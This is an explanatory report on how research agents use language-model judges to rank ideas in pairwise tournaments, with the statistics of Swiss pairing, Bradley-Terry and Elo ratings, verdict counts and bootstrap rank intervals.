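# Reliability of language-model judges that rank their own system's research ideas in tournaments

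## What an idea tournament is and how three research agents run one

An idea tournament ranks research ideas by comparing them two at a time. A language model reads a pair of ideas and picks the better one. After it has judged many pairs, a rule turns the wins and losses into a ranked list. Several research agents, which are systems that use language models to propose and sometimes test scientific hypotheses, contain a tournament of this kind.

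Three agents show the main ways of running an idea tournament. A Stanford group built the first in 2024 to study whether AI can produce research ideas as good as those of human experts. Google described its system, Co-Scientist, in February 2025, and the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse followed with Robin in May. Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026).

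Ideas ranked near the top go to a scientist, a laboratory or the next round of writing, and most of the others are dropped. In two of these three agents, the model that judges the ideas either wrote them or comes from the same developer's line of models as the one that did. Anyone who runs such a tournament or acts on its results needs to know how reliable the ranking is.

### Why an agent needs a ranking

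A language model can write ideas much faster than people can read them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had the Stanford agent write 4,000 short "seed ideas" on each of seven topics in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Filtering out near-duplicates left about 5% of them, or roughly 200 ideas per topic and 1,400 in all.

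In the same study, 79 expert reviewers each took between two and seven ideas, had a week to finish, and earned $25 per review. On the same terms, one review of each of the 1,400 ideas would cost $35,000 and require at least 200 reviewers. One review per idea would also be weak evidence, because even good experts find it hard to judge a project that nobody has carried out.

Testing is slower still when it requires living cells. Robin looks for existing drugs that might treat a given disease, and each candidate has to be tested in cells to see whether it has the hoped-for effect. *ROBIN* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent proposed 30 candidates in its first round and that the researchers tested five. For each experiment, the cells had to grow for another week after they had covered the plate. A laboratory can run only a handful of such tests at a time, so someone or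 something has to choose which candidates to test.

The strategy of generating many ideas and discarding most of them depends on that choice. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction of a model's ideas to be good, so they concluded that it was worth generating many and then searching for the exceptional ones. How well this works depends on how well the ranker identifies those ideas. If the ranker did no better than chance, its top ten out of 4,000 would be no better on average than the first ten ideas the model wrote, and generating the other 3,990 would have wasted computing.

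### Why builders ask for comparisons instead of scores

One way to rank 200 ideas is to ask a model to score each out of ten, which takes 200 calls. Si and colleagues tested direct scoring on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, using the papers' review scores and accept-or-reject decisions. Models that had to predict those scores or decisions directly were poorly calibrated, meaning that their numbers did not match the real ones. The researchers then rewrote the papers as project proposals, randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked models which of the two had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

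A likely reason is that marks, unlike comparisons, need a stable scale. The model marks each idea in a separate call, with no record of the marks it gave to others, so two 7s mean the same thing only if it applies the same standard every time. And if most ideas get a 7 or an 8, the ranking is largely a list of ties. A comparison puts both ideas into a single call, and the model only has to order them. The Stanford agent still uses marks from 1 to 10 to sort the published papers it retrieves as background reading, where mistakes matter less.

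But comparing every pair gets expensive, because each comparison takes a paid model call and a pool of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for 10 ideas, 435 for 30, and 19,900 for 200. Far fewer calls may be enough, so most of the design work in a tournament goes into deciding which pairs to skip.

A tournament ranking also shows only which ideas the model preferred to which others, not whether any of them is worth pursuing. Some idea finishes first even when all of them are bad. A score of 3 out of 10 would warn readers that the winner is weak, but a perfect record of wins looks the same in a strong pool as in a hopeless one.

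### The parts of a tournament

The *judge* is the language model that compares two ideas and picks the better one. A *verdict* is its answer on one pair of ideas presented in a particular order. The definition includes the order because a judge may change its answer when the ideas swap places. To guard against this, an operator can have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts from 45 to 90 for ten ideas. A *tournament* is a set of these pairwise comparisons together with the rule that turns the verdicts into a ranking.

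The schedule determines which ideas meet. In a *round robin*, every idea meets every other idea. *Swiss pairing*, which comes from chess, proceeds in rounds and matches ideas that have similar numbers of points so far. With eight ideas, a round robin needs 28 comparisons, while Swiss pairing needs 12, four in each of three rounds. The four winners of the first round play each other in the second, as do the four losers. The two ideas with two wins then meet in the third round, and one finishes with three wins. Swiss pairing needs fewer comparisons because it skips mismatches, such as an idea with two wins against one with none, where the result would probably add little.

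A rating rule then converts results into numbers. The simplest rule counts wins. An *Elo rating*, which also comes from chess, goes up or down after each match depending on how the result differs from what the two ratings predicted. The *Bradley-Terry model* fits a score for each idea to all the results at once, assuming that the chance of one idea beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

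A *model family* consists of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. A tournament is *self-judged* when the judge is the model that wrote the ideas or another model from its family. The worry is that a judge with the same training as the writer may have the same blind spots and may also prefer the writer's phrasing.

### Five Swiss rounds in the Stanford agent

Si and colleagues' agent is the simplest of the three, and it is self-judged because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both writes and ranks the ideas. It first collects up to 120 papers on the topic from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The prompt for each batch of ideas contains six worked examples, ten papers drawn at random from the best search results, and the titles of all the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

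The instruction does not work very well. To find repeats, a small separate model converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the agent drops ideas whose lists are too similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8, a threshold the researchers set after looking at examples). This crude filter removes about 95% of the ideas, far more than the tournament does, so the judge never compares most of what the agent writes.

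The surviving ideas, written as full project proposals, go through five Swiss rounds. A win earns one point, so every proposal finishes with a score between 0 and 5. The judge gets plain instructions with no worked examples, because neither examples nor asking the model to reason step by step brought a significant gain on the conference papers.

With 200 proposals, each round has 100 comparisons, so five rounds cover 500, or about 2.5% of all possible pairs. If every proposal always meets one with the same number of points, half of each group wins and half loses. After five rounds, about six proposals have five points, 31 have four, 62 have three, 62 have two, 31 have one and six have none. These proportions follow from the schedule alone and would be the same with an excellent judge or a random one. The top of the list is therefore a tie among about six proposals. The study needed 49 top-ranked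 ideas across its seven topics, an average of seven per topic. Wherever a topic needed more than six, some of the picks had to come from the roughly 31 proposals with four points, and the points did not distinguish between them.

Si and colleagues chose five rounds by experiment. They ran the ranker on the 1,200 conference papers for one to six rounds and compared the average review scores of its top ten and bottom ten papers. The gap was 0.95 points after four rounds, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six. With only ten papers at each end, a rise and fall of that size could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that a new tournament should stop at five. More rounds should normally help, if only by breaking ties.

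The agent uses its ranking only once. The top proposals went directly into a blind review, where experts scored them against ideas by human researchers. The Stanford group called the ranker "still far from perfect", so the first author also picked a second set of 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand. The two sets had 17 ideas in common.

### Robin's round robin and its ceiling of 300 pairs

Robin runs two tournaments in a row. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the literature and writes the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares them, so Robin is the only one of the three agents whose tournament is not self-judged. Nature Asia's (2026) Japanese press release on the Nature paper names the same two models.

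The user gives Robin the name of a disease, which in the published work was dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposes ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. For each mechanism, a literature-search agent writes a report that includes a laboratory test, or assay, that could show whether a drug acts on it. The judge compares the reports in pairs, and Robin keeps only the winner. In this case, the winning report proposed an assay of how well cells at the back of the eye swallow debris.

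The second tournament starts from that goal. Robin proposes 30 existing drugs that might improve the process, and another search agent writes a long report on each one, including its drawbacks. The judge compares these reports on the strength of the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacological profile, and the methods of the studies behind it. People review the resulting list and decide what to test.

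The judge has to rank more precisely when choosing an assay than when choosing drugs. It must put the best assay first, because everything afterward depends on that single winner, but it only has to get the promising drugs into the top five, in any order. A judge that is decent at sorting good from bad but poor at separating the best from the second best would therefore do much more damage at the assay stage.

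Ghareeb and colleagues use a full round robin for pools of up to 25 hypotheses. For larger pools, Robin draws 300 pairs at random. Because 25 hypotheses make exactly 300 pairs, Robin never makes more than 300 comparisons. The ten assays needed only 45. A full round robin of the 30 drugs would have needed 435, and the 300 random pairs covered 69% of these, so the average drug was compared with 20 of the other 29.

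That is generous coverage for a pool of 30, but it would drop if someone used Robin's settings, with the same ceiling, for a larger pool. With 100 hypotheses, each would get six comparisons on average. With 200, each would get only three, which is fewer than in the Stanford agent, and against opponents chosen at random. Random drawing also gives some hypotheses more comparisons than others. Robin's rating rule is better suited to this than a count of wins, because it fits a Bradley-Terry model (under the longer name Bradley-Terry-Luce), which accounts for the strength of each hypothesis's opponents.

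To create the judge's instructions, the researchers first asked domain experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug candidates. They then gave the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and had it write a prompt that would lead the judge to decide as the experts had. This is a sensible way to bring expert criteria into the tournament, but later agreement between the judge and experts counts for less as an independent check because it partly measures how well the prompt was tuned.

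After the laboratory work, the agent analyses the results and proposes a new set of drugs. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, present this single continuous workflow, from hypothesis to data to follow-up, as the main advance. It matters for the tournament because it adds new measurements from outside the models between rounds of ideas.

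### A running Elo table in Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the most elaborate of the three tournaments, one that never quite finishes. All of the system's agents run on Google's Gemini models, so the tournament is self-judged. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a Proximity agent groups them by similarity. A Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, checking them for correctness, quality and novelty. A Ranking agent runs the tournament. An Evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses into new ones, and a Meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates for the rest of the system. A supervisor agent coordinates the work, much of it in parallel.

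New hypotheses therefore keep arriving during the tournament, each with a starting Elo rating of 1200. A rating has meaning only in relation to the other hypotheses in the same run. Elo suits a growing pool because each match changes only the two ratings involved, so the system can add a hypothesis without starting again.

The Ranking agent picks matches without organizing them into rounds. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new or top-ranked ones. Both preferences make sense as ways to save computing. A match between two versions of the same idea helps decide which to keep. A new hypothesis needs matches before its rating is reliable, and the order near the top matters more than in the middle.

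The preferences also have side effects. If hypotheses are mostly matched with similar ones, fewer matches connect different groups, and a comparison between the best idea in each group rests on less evidence than the ratings alone would lead a reader to think. A hypothesis that loses its first few matches also gets fewer chances to recover, because it is soon neither new nor highly ranked. A couple of mistaken early verdicts could therefore leave a good idea with a low rank.

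The judge decides matches between top-ranked hypotheses after working through a simulated scientific debate of several turns, and decides the other matches with a single-turn comparison. This puts the extra computing where mistakes matter most, but the ratings at the top and bottom of the table come from different procedures, so an error rate measured on one may not hold for the other.

Google DeepMind traces the idea to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II, which improved by playing. Idea tournaments also use matches and ratings, but they decide wins differently. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program that wins more games is better at Go. In an idea tournament, the judge's opinion determines the winner. A hypothesis has a high rating because the judge has often preferred it, and it may or may not be right.

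This matters more in Co-Scientist than in the other two agents because its Evolution agent builds on the hypotheses the judge ranks highest, so the judge's preferences, good or bad, can pass into the next generation. The system does have other sources of correction. Google DeepMind reports that most of its computing goes into verifying hypotheses by checking their claims against the scientific literature and databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules. These checks can catch false claims about what is already known, but they are much less useful for judging whether an untested hypothesis will hold up.

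Rankings of this kind have also reached, or will soon reach, many more people than the teams that built the systems. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that individual researchers would get access to Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

### The three designs side by side

| | Stanford agent | Robin | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o4-mini | Gemini |
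| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini |
| Pairing | Five Swiss rounds | All pairs up to 25 ideas; 300 random pairs above that | Continuous; favours similar, new and top-ranked ideas |
| Rating rule | One point per win | Bradley-Terry fit | Elo, starting at 1200 |
| Use of the ranking | Top ideas go to expert reviewers | Top assay sets the goal; top drugs go to the laboratory | Top ideas go to the scientist and seed new ideas |

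The amount of evidence behind each rank varies widely. Each proposal in the Stanford agent gets five verdicts, each Robin assay nine, and each Robin drug about 20. In Co-Scientist the number depends on how new the hypothesis is and how well it has done, so two hypotheses with adjacent ranks may have very different numbers of verdicts. A ranked list doesn't show these differences, which is a good reason to publish the number of comparisons next to each rating.

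The schedule also limits how thoroughly anyone can check the judge's consistency afterwards. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the contradiction can be detected only if all three pairs have been compared. Robin's ten assays form 120 trios, and a full round robin covers every one. Two hundred proposals form 1.3 million trios, but five Swiss rounds can complete fewer than 700 of them because each proposal has at most five opponents. An operator who wants to test the judge as well as use it needs a smaller pool or extra comparisons. The operator also needs to keep each verdict and the order in which the judge saw the two ideas, not just the final scores.

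The models in the Stanford agent and in Robin date from 2024 and 2025, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how accurate a current judge is. The designs do not depend on these models. Anyone can use a newer model with the same schedule and rating rule, and the arithmetic above still applies.

### Self-agreement, bias and validity

People can mean any of three things when they ask whether a judge is reliable, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another.

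A self-consistent judge gives the same verdict each time it compares the same pair, and its verdicts on different pairs fit into a single ranking. Robin's judge does well on the first, simpler requirement. When Ghareeb and colleagues repeated identical comparisons, it chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time, against 61% for human experts. Coin tosses would have matched 50% of the time, so the experts were only somewhat more consistent than chance. But the 88% measures only consistency. A judge that always picked the first idea shown would score 100%, as long as the order stayed the same.

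That judge would be biased, which is a separate failing. Something other than merit pushes a biased judge's verdicts in a consistent direction, such as an idea's position in the prompt or the fact that the judge's own model wrote it. To detect a bias, researchers can change only the suspected cause, for instance by swapping the two ideas. Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal the bias, because it affects every repetition in the same way.

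Validity is how well the ranking matches what people want from it, and establishing it takes evidence from outside the tournament. It also depends on what they want. Reviewers in the Stanford study separately scored novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and a ranking could track one of these and miss the rest. The Stanford judge was selected for how well it could tell which conference papers a committee had accepted, which is different from all four.

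A judge for Robin's second tournament that always preferred the drug with more published papers would be close to perfect on every test of self-agreement. It would give the same verdict every time, and its verdicts would never contradict each other, because paper counts form a single order. It would also pass the usual tests for bias, since swapping the two reports or changing which model wrote them would not change its verdict. But it would only rank drugs by fame, and the most famous drugs may be the worst place to start a search for treatments that nobody has thought of.

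## Turning pairwise verdicts into ratings

The same verdicts can produce different rankings, including different top fives, depending on the rule used to convert wins and losses into ratings. How much a gap between two ratings means depends on how many verdicts the ratings are based on and which pairs those verdicts cover.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every idea one positive score. If idea A has score *a* and idea B has score *b*, then

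P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

An idea with a score of 3 beats an idea with a score of 1 three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. Most software takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and stretches the result onto the scale that chess uses. With *R* for the rating on that scale, the same model reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*A − *R*B)/400))

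An idea rated 100 points above another wins 64% of the time. The win rate rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. The zero point is arbitrary. *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament for models that act as therapists, centres its ratings on 100, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres them on 1500.

Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Bradley came to it through taste tests, where tasters can say which of two samples they prefer but have no natural scale for scoring a single sample.

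To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beat B *w* times and lost to B *l* times, that pair contributes

*w* ln(*a* / (*a* + *b*)) + *l* ln(*b* / (*a* + *b*))

to the log-likelihood, and the program maximises the sum over all pairs. At the maximum, the number of wins that the model expects for each idea, given the opponents it met, equals the number it actually had. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a simple way to get there. Start with equal scores. Replace each idea's score with its number of wins divided by a sum over its matches, in which each match adds 1/(own score + opponent's score). Rescale and repeat until the scores stop moving. This takes no model calls, so refitting costs almost nothing.

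The taste test example in *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) shows what the fit adds to a count of wins. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product but never compared the third with the fourth.

| Version | Wins | Comparisons | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 0.143 |

Version 1 has the second-most wins but the lowest score, because it was compared more than twice as often as version 3 or version 4 and lost most of the time. The fit also predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although nobody tasted those two against each other. In a full round robin with the same number of verdicts on every pair, the fitted scores and the win counts always give the same order. Robin's ten assays would therefore have been ranked the same either way, but its 30 drugs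 might not have been, because their pairs were drawn at random.

The model depends on three assumptions. First, each idea has one score that holds against every opponent, so if A beats B two times out of three and B beats C two times out of three, A must beat C four times out of five. A judge that weighs novelty in one pair and feasibility in another can break this rule, and may even produce circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Second, verdicts must be independent of one another, given the scores. Third, the comparisons must connect the whole pool, because two groups of ideas can't be placed on one scale if no idea in the first was compared with an idea in the second.

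The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a close relative in 1927. In his model, an item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, and the judge reports which of two impressions was stronger. In the simplest version,

P(A beats B) = Φ(*m*A − *m*B)

where *m* is the average impression and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. An operator can choose whichever the software offers and worry about other things.

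### When the fit has no answer

The Bradley-Terry fit has a unique solution only if, however the ideas are split into two groups, each group contains an idea that beat one in the other. The mathematician L. R. Ford set out this condition in 1957. Hunter explains that if one group won every match against the other, doubling the winning group's scores always makes the results more probable, so the scores grow without limit.

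This problem is common in idea tournaments, since a single unbeaten or winless idea is enough to cause it. Without ties, three Swiss rounds among eight ideas always leave one unbeaten and one winless. The Stanford agent's five rounds leave about six of 200 proposals unbeaten, so a plain fit would give no finite score to the proposals the operator cares about most. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps will still print scores for them, but those scores depend on how many steps it ran.

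The usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, for example, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. The fit then always has a solution, but the penalty partly determines the size of an unbeaten idea's lead. Extra matches against strong opponents are a better remedy when the budget allows them.

The common practice is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which ranks models by expert votes on the research ideas they write, does this for both "Tie" and "Both Bad" votes. Its main ranking therefore treats two poor ideas the same as two excellent ones that tie.

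### Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches

Elo uses the same curve but updates ratings after each match instead of fitting them all together:

new *R*A = *R*A + *K*(*S*A − *E*A)

*S*A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *E*A is A's chance of winning, as predicted from the curve before the match, and *K* sets the step size. A common choice is *K* = 32.

Suppose A and B both start at 1200 and A wins. Each had a 50% chance according to the curve, so A gains 16 points and rises to 1216, while B falls to 1184. Then B wins the rematch. B's predicted chance was only 45.4%, so B gains 17.5 points. A ends near 1198.5 and B near 1201.5, although each has won once. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead.

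Three points hardly matter, but the effect grows with longer winning streaks. If A wins five matches and B then wins the next five, the same arithmetic leaves A at 1175 and B at 1225. A reader would take that 50-point gap to mean that B wins 57% of the time, although each has won half the matches.

The order of matches affects the ratings because later results count for more. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but the text of an idea doesn't change between matches. When a system runs comparisons in parallel, the order may not be chosen deliberately. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) fixed its pairings in advance but updated the ratings in the order in which the model's answers came back, so a slow server can change the ranking.

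*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for one idea is proportional to the sum of *S* − *E* over all its matches. Elo updates the score using one term of that sum at a time, and uses each match only once. A full fit adds up all the terms before each update and repeats until the sum reaches zero. The order of the matches therefore doesn't affect the fit, and an even record between two ideas gives them equal scores.

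Liu and colleagues compared Elo with the full fit on 4,321 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The two methods produced similar overall rankings and predicted votes about equally well, but they disagreed about a few models of similar strength. Even when averaged over 1,000 random orders, Elo placed Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, largely because Koala had many wins over weak opponents. The full fit ranked Vicuna higher. Order dependence is therefore mostly a problem when competitors are close in strength, as the fifth and sixth ideas in a ranking usually are.

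Some operators keep Elo but average it over many shuffles of the same verdicts, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) does, so that the ratings don't depend on any one order. But anyone who has saved the verdicts can just as easily run the full fit, and recent evaluation work often does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose it for this reason in *SciArena*, a platform where researchers vote on models' answers to questions about scientific literature. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports it alongside Elo.

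Elo is also weak in short tournaments, because an idea's early rating partly reflects how many matches it has played. An idea that wins its first five matches against opponents with the same rating gains 16 points each time and rises from 1200 to 1280, whether its real advantage is 100 points or 500. A system that keeps adding ideas, as Co-Scientist does, can still use Elo to choose the next match, then refit all the ratings with Bradley-Terry before reporting them.

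### How many verdicts a gap needs

If two ideas are 100 points apart, the better one wins 64% of the time. If they were equal, the share of wins over *n* comparisons by the judge would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. A 64% share falls outside the usual 95% range if 1.96 standard errors are no more than 14 percentage points, which requires at least 49 verdicts.

Fifty verdicts is the bare minimum. With that many, the observed share will fall below 64% about half the time, and the test will then miss a real gap. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about 100 verdicts.

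| Real gap | Win rate of the better idea | Verdicts needed if the observed rate matches it | Verdicts needed to find it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 190 | 380 |
| 100 points | 64% | 50 | 100 |
| 200 points | 76% | 14 | 27 |

These are direct verdicts on a single pair. In a tournament, most of an idea's matches are against other opponents, and they help only indirectly. If the ideas are close in strength and the pairings well mixed, the standard error of the gap between two ratings is roughly 490 points divided by the square root of the number of verdicts per idea. (Each verdict between equals carries 1/4 of a unit of information about the log-odds, so the variance of a gap is about 8 divided by the verdicts per idea, and one unit of log-odds is 174 points.)

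The standard error is about 110 points for a Robin drug with 20 verdicts and at least 220 for a Stanford proposal with five. Even with an unbiased judge, the verdicts alone could separate two drugs only if they were more than 200 points apart. Separating ideas 100 points apart takes about 90 verdicts for each idea, or 900 in total for a pool of 20.

Ratings can remain uncertain even after many comparisons, as Bradley's taste test shows. Versions 3 and 4 each took part in more than 110 comparisons, and version 3's fitted score is 82 points higher on the Elo scale. The variances that Bradley publishes give a standard error of 55 points for that gap, so the 95% interval runs from version 4 being 26 points better to version 3 being 190 points better.

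### Why asking the same judge again is weak evidence

Putting each close pair to the judge 50 times, as these numbers might lead an operator to do, would measure the judge's preference very precisely but provide much less evidence about which idea is better.

Repeating a comparison averages out random error but not the judge's biases. If two ideas are equally good but one is written in a style the judge likes, that one might win 64% of the time. After 50 verdicts, the gap would look real. After 500, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from 60% to 68%, which accurately estimates how often the judge prefers that idea but wrongly suggests that the idea is better. The standard error formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, but all 500 share the same bias.

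Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe a related failure as becoming "more confidently wrong". They simulated several judges that differed in how well they could tell good from bad, then fitted a plain Bradley-Terry model that ignored the difference. As the number of verdicts grew, the model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often, because the estimates were slightly off and more data narrowed the intervals without correcting the estimates.

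At some settings, repeating a comparison doesn't even average out chance. *SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026), an agent that writes code for scientific tasks, sets its judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely answer each time. Asking that judge the same question ten times would give nearly identical answers and almost no new information.

Extra calls therefore help more when they change something about the comparison. New opponents average out quirks of a single pairing, but not a judge's general bias toward an idea's style. Swapping the order of the two ideas exposes position bias. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to recover a paper's research idea from its list of references, collects four verdicts per match by having two models that wrote neither hypothesis judge the pair in both orders. This is better than four verdicts from one model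 in one order, but any estimate of uncertainty should still treat them as the opinions of two judges.

### Round robin, Swiss and adaptive pairing

A round robin gives the most evidence but requires the most matches. A common rule for Swiss tournaments sets the number of rounds at the base-2 logarithm of the number of entrants, rounded up. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses this rule to rank debate strategies. Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to choose each match, and the operator controls the total number of matches by setting the budget.

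| Scheme | Matches, 20 ideas | Matches, 100 ideas | Verdicts per idea | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 190 | 4,950 | 19 or 99 | 110 or 49 points |
| Swiss | 50 | 350 | 5 or 7 | At least 220 or 185 points |
| Adaptive | Set by budget | Set by budget | More for contenders | Smallest near the top |

These counts assume one verdict per match, and the standard errors come from the rough formula above. For very small pools, Swiss pairing doesn't reduce the number of matches. For example, *Reconstruction* runs three rounds for four hypotheses, and without rematches that covers all six pairs.

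Swiss and adaptive pairing reduce the number of matches needed by skipping mismatches, and the reduction is larger when the ideas differ widely in quality. The information in a match is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first idea wins. It is highest when the two ideas are equal and falls to a third of that at a rating gap of 400 points. If a filter has already removed the weak ideas, few matches are that lopsided, so the reduction is smaller.

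Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, measured the trade-off in a simulation of 100 items with known true values. A round robin of 4,950 comparisons produced ratings that correlated with the true values at about 0.96. With roughly 550 comparisons, Swiss pairing did better than a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs, and their own variant, which picks the pairs with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), did better still. These are best-case figures because the simulated judge was noisy but unbiased and every item had a single true value. The study also tested Swiss pairing only with Elo-style scores and the Bradley-Terry fit only with random pairs, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the pairing.

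Huang and Zhou got a very different result with a real judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 232 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference. Elo ratings from 1,160 comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.41 with human reviewers' scores, while the ranking from eight Swiss rounds, or 928 comparisons, had a correlation of only 0.08. On all 11,513 scored submissions, however, the two methods agreed about equally well with the human scores on which papers to accept, once each had a cut-off that rejected the right share. The low correlation on the smaller set is therefore no reason to dismiss Swiss pairing. It may be partly due to the scoring, because Huang and Zhou ranked the Swiss papers by their win-loss records. Swiss pairing gives strong papers strong opponents, so their records understate their quality.

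A simple fix is to use temporary scores only for choosing matches and to compute the final ratings in a separate fit. *HumorRank* (2026), a tournament for models that write jokes, does this. It pairs entrants of similar strength, prefers pairs that have met least often, and then fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the matches.

Adaptive pairing can also drop weak candidates altogether. SciNav compares candidate programs in pairs, keeps the best few and writes new versions of them, within a fixed number of comparisons. Zhang and Sun found that this worked better than choosing programs at random or by scores from a model. With elimination, an unlucky early loss does even more harm than in Co-Scientist, because a discarded idea gets no more matches.

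For a pool of 100 ideas, one reasonable compromise is seven Swiss rounds, followed by a round robin among the top 20 with each pair judged in both orders. This takes 350 + 380 = 730 verdicts, whereas a full round robin takes 4,950, or 9,900 with both orders. The second stage compares the top ideas more precisely because the final choice is made among them. The cut at 20 should stay generous because the first stage is too noisy to separate ideas of similar quality.

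### When the choice of pairs changes the ratings

Refitting removes the effect of match order but not the effect of which ideas were paired. If the one-score assumption holds, the choice of pairs affects only how precise the ratings are. If it fails, the choice can also affect the values the ratings converge to, however many matches are played.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and colleagues (2025) prove in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system* that Elo ratings can depend on how often each pair of players meets. For any fixed mix of pairings that connects the pool, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. But whenever a single score per player can't reproduce all the win rates, some other mix of pairings leads to a different set. Each set is also the maximum-likelihood fit for its mix of pairings, so Bradley-Terry ratings have the same problem.

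The choice of which pairs to compare can change the ranking even when the judge's preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points. If the schedule includes only A against B and B against C, A finishes first, 294 points above C. If it includes only B against C and C against A, B finishes first and A finishes last, 294 points behind.

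Hamilton and colleagues simulated a milder version with three players of rock-paper-scissors, each of whom favoured a different move. The ratings drifted toward one point when players 1 and 2 met in 80% of the games, and toward another when players 1 and 3 did. This dependence on the pairings helps explain why ratings may never settle if the pairings themselves respond to the ratings, as they do in Co-Scientist. Every change in the pairings shifts the point toward which the ratings drift. Whether this matters in practice depends on how far a judge's verdicts depart from a single order, which an operator has to measure. In the meantime, a balanced schedule among the finalists is a simple safeguard, because every finalist then faces the same opponents.

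### Putting intervals on ranks

Most readers of a tournament look at ranks, but a rating's standard error doesn't translate directly into a range of ranks. The bootstrap gives that range with no further calls to the language model. The operator draws verdicts at random from the original set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the rating model and records each idea's rank. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of an idea's ranks form its interval. The share of refits in which the idea reaches the top five is even more useful.

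Zhao and colleagues use 100 resamples for the ratings in SciArena. That is a little low for ranks, because only two or three resamples determine each end of a 95% interval. If the judge saw each pair several times or in both orders, the operator should resample whole pairs, with all their verdicts, so that repeated verdicts aren't counted as independent. Resampling will often leave some idea without a loss, so the fit needs the penalty on extreme scores.

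A top-five list needs these intervals because a tournament produces a convincing leader even when all the ideas are equally good. If a judge decides matches among 20 such ideas by coin toss, each idea wins 9.5 of its 19 round-robin matches on average, but the luckiest one will typically win 13 or 14. The fit then gives that idea a rating about 150 points above the average. A list that shows only ratings would present it as a clear winner, but its bootstrap interval would be wide and overlap many others.

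The intervals also affect how a laboratory should use the list. Robin's researchers tested five of 30 drugs. If the drugs ranked fourth to twelfth each reach the top five in about a third of the refits, the tournament results don't separate them, and the laboratory can reasonably choose among them by cost, safety or variety. If five drugs each reach the top five in 95% of the refits, the judge's preference is clear. But the bootstrap only resamples verdicts the judge has already given, so the intervals don't widen to reflect a bias that all the verdicts share.

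## Testing whether the verdicts fit a single order

A rating rule produces a ranked list from any set of verdicts, even when no ranking agrees with all of them. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A (a circular triad), every ranking of the three ideas contradicts at least one verdict. Counting such contradictions is one of the easiest checks on a judge because an operator doesn't need to know which ideas are good, but it tests only whether the judge's verdicts are consistent with each other.

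### Transitivity when verdicts vary

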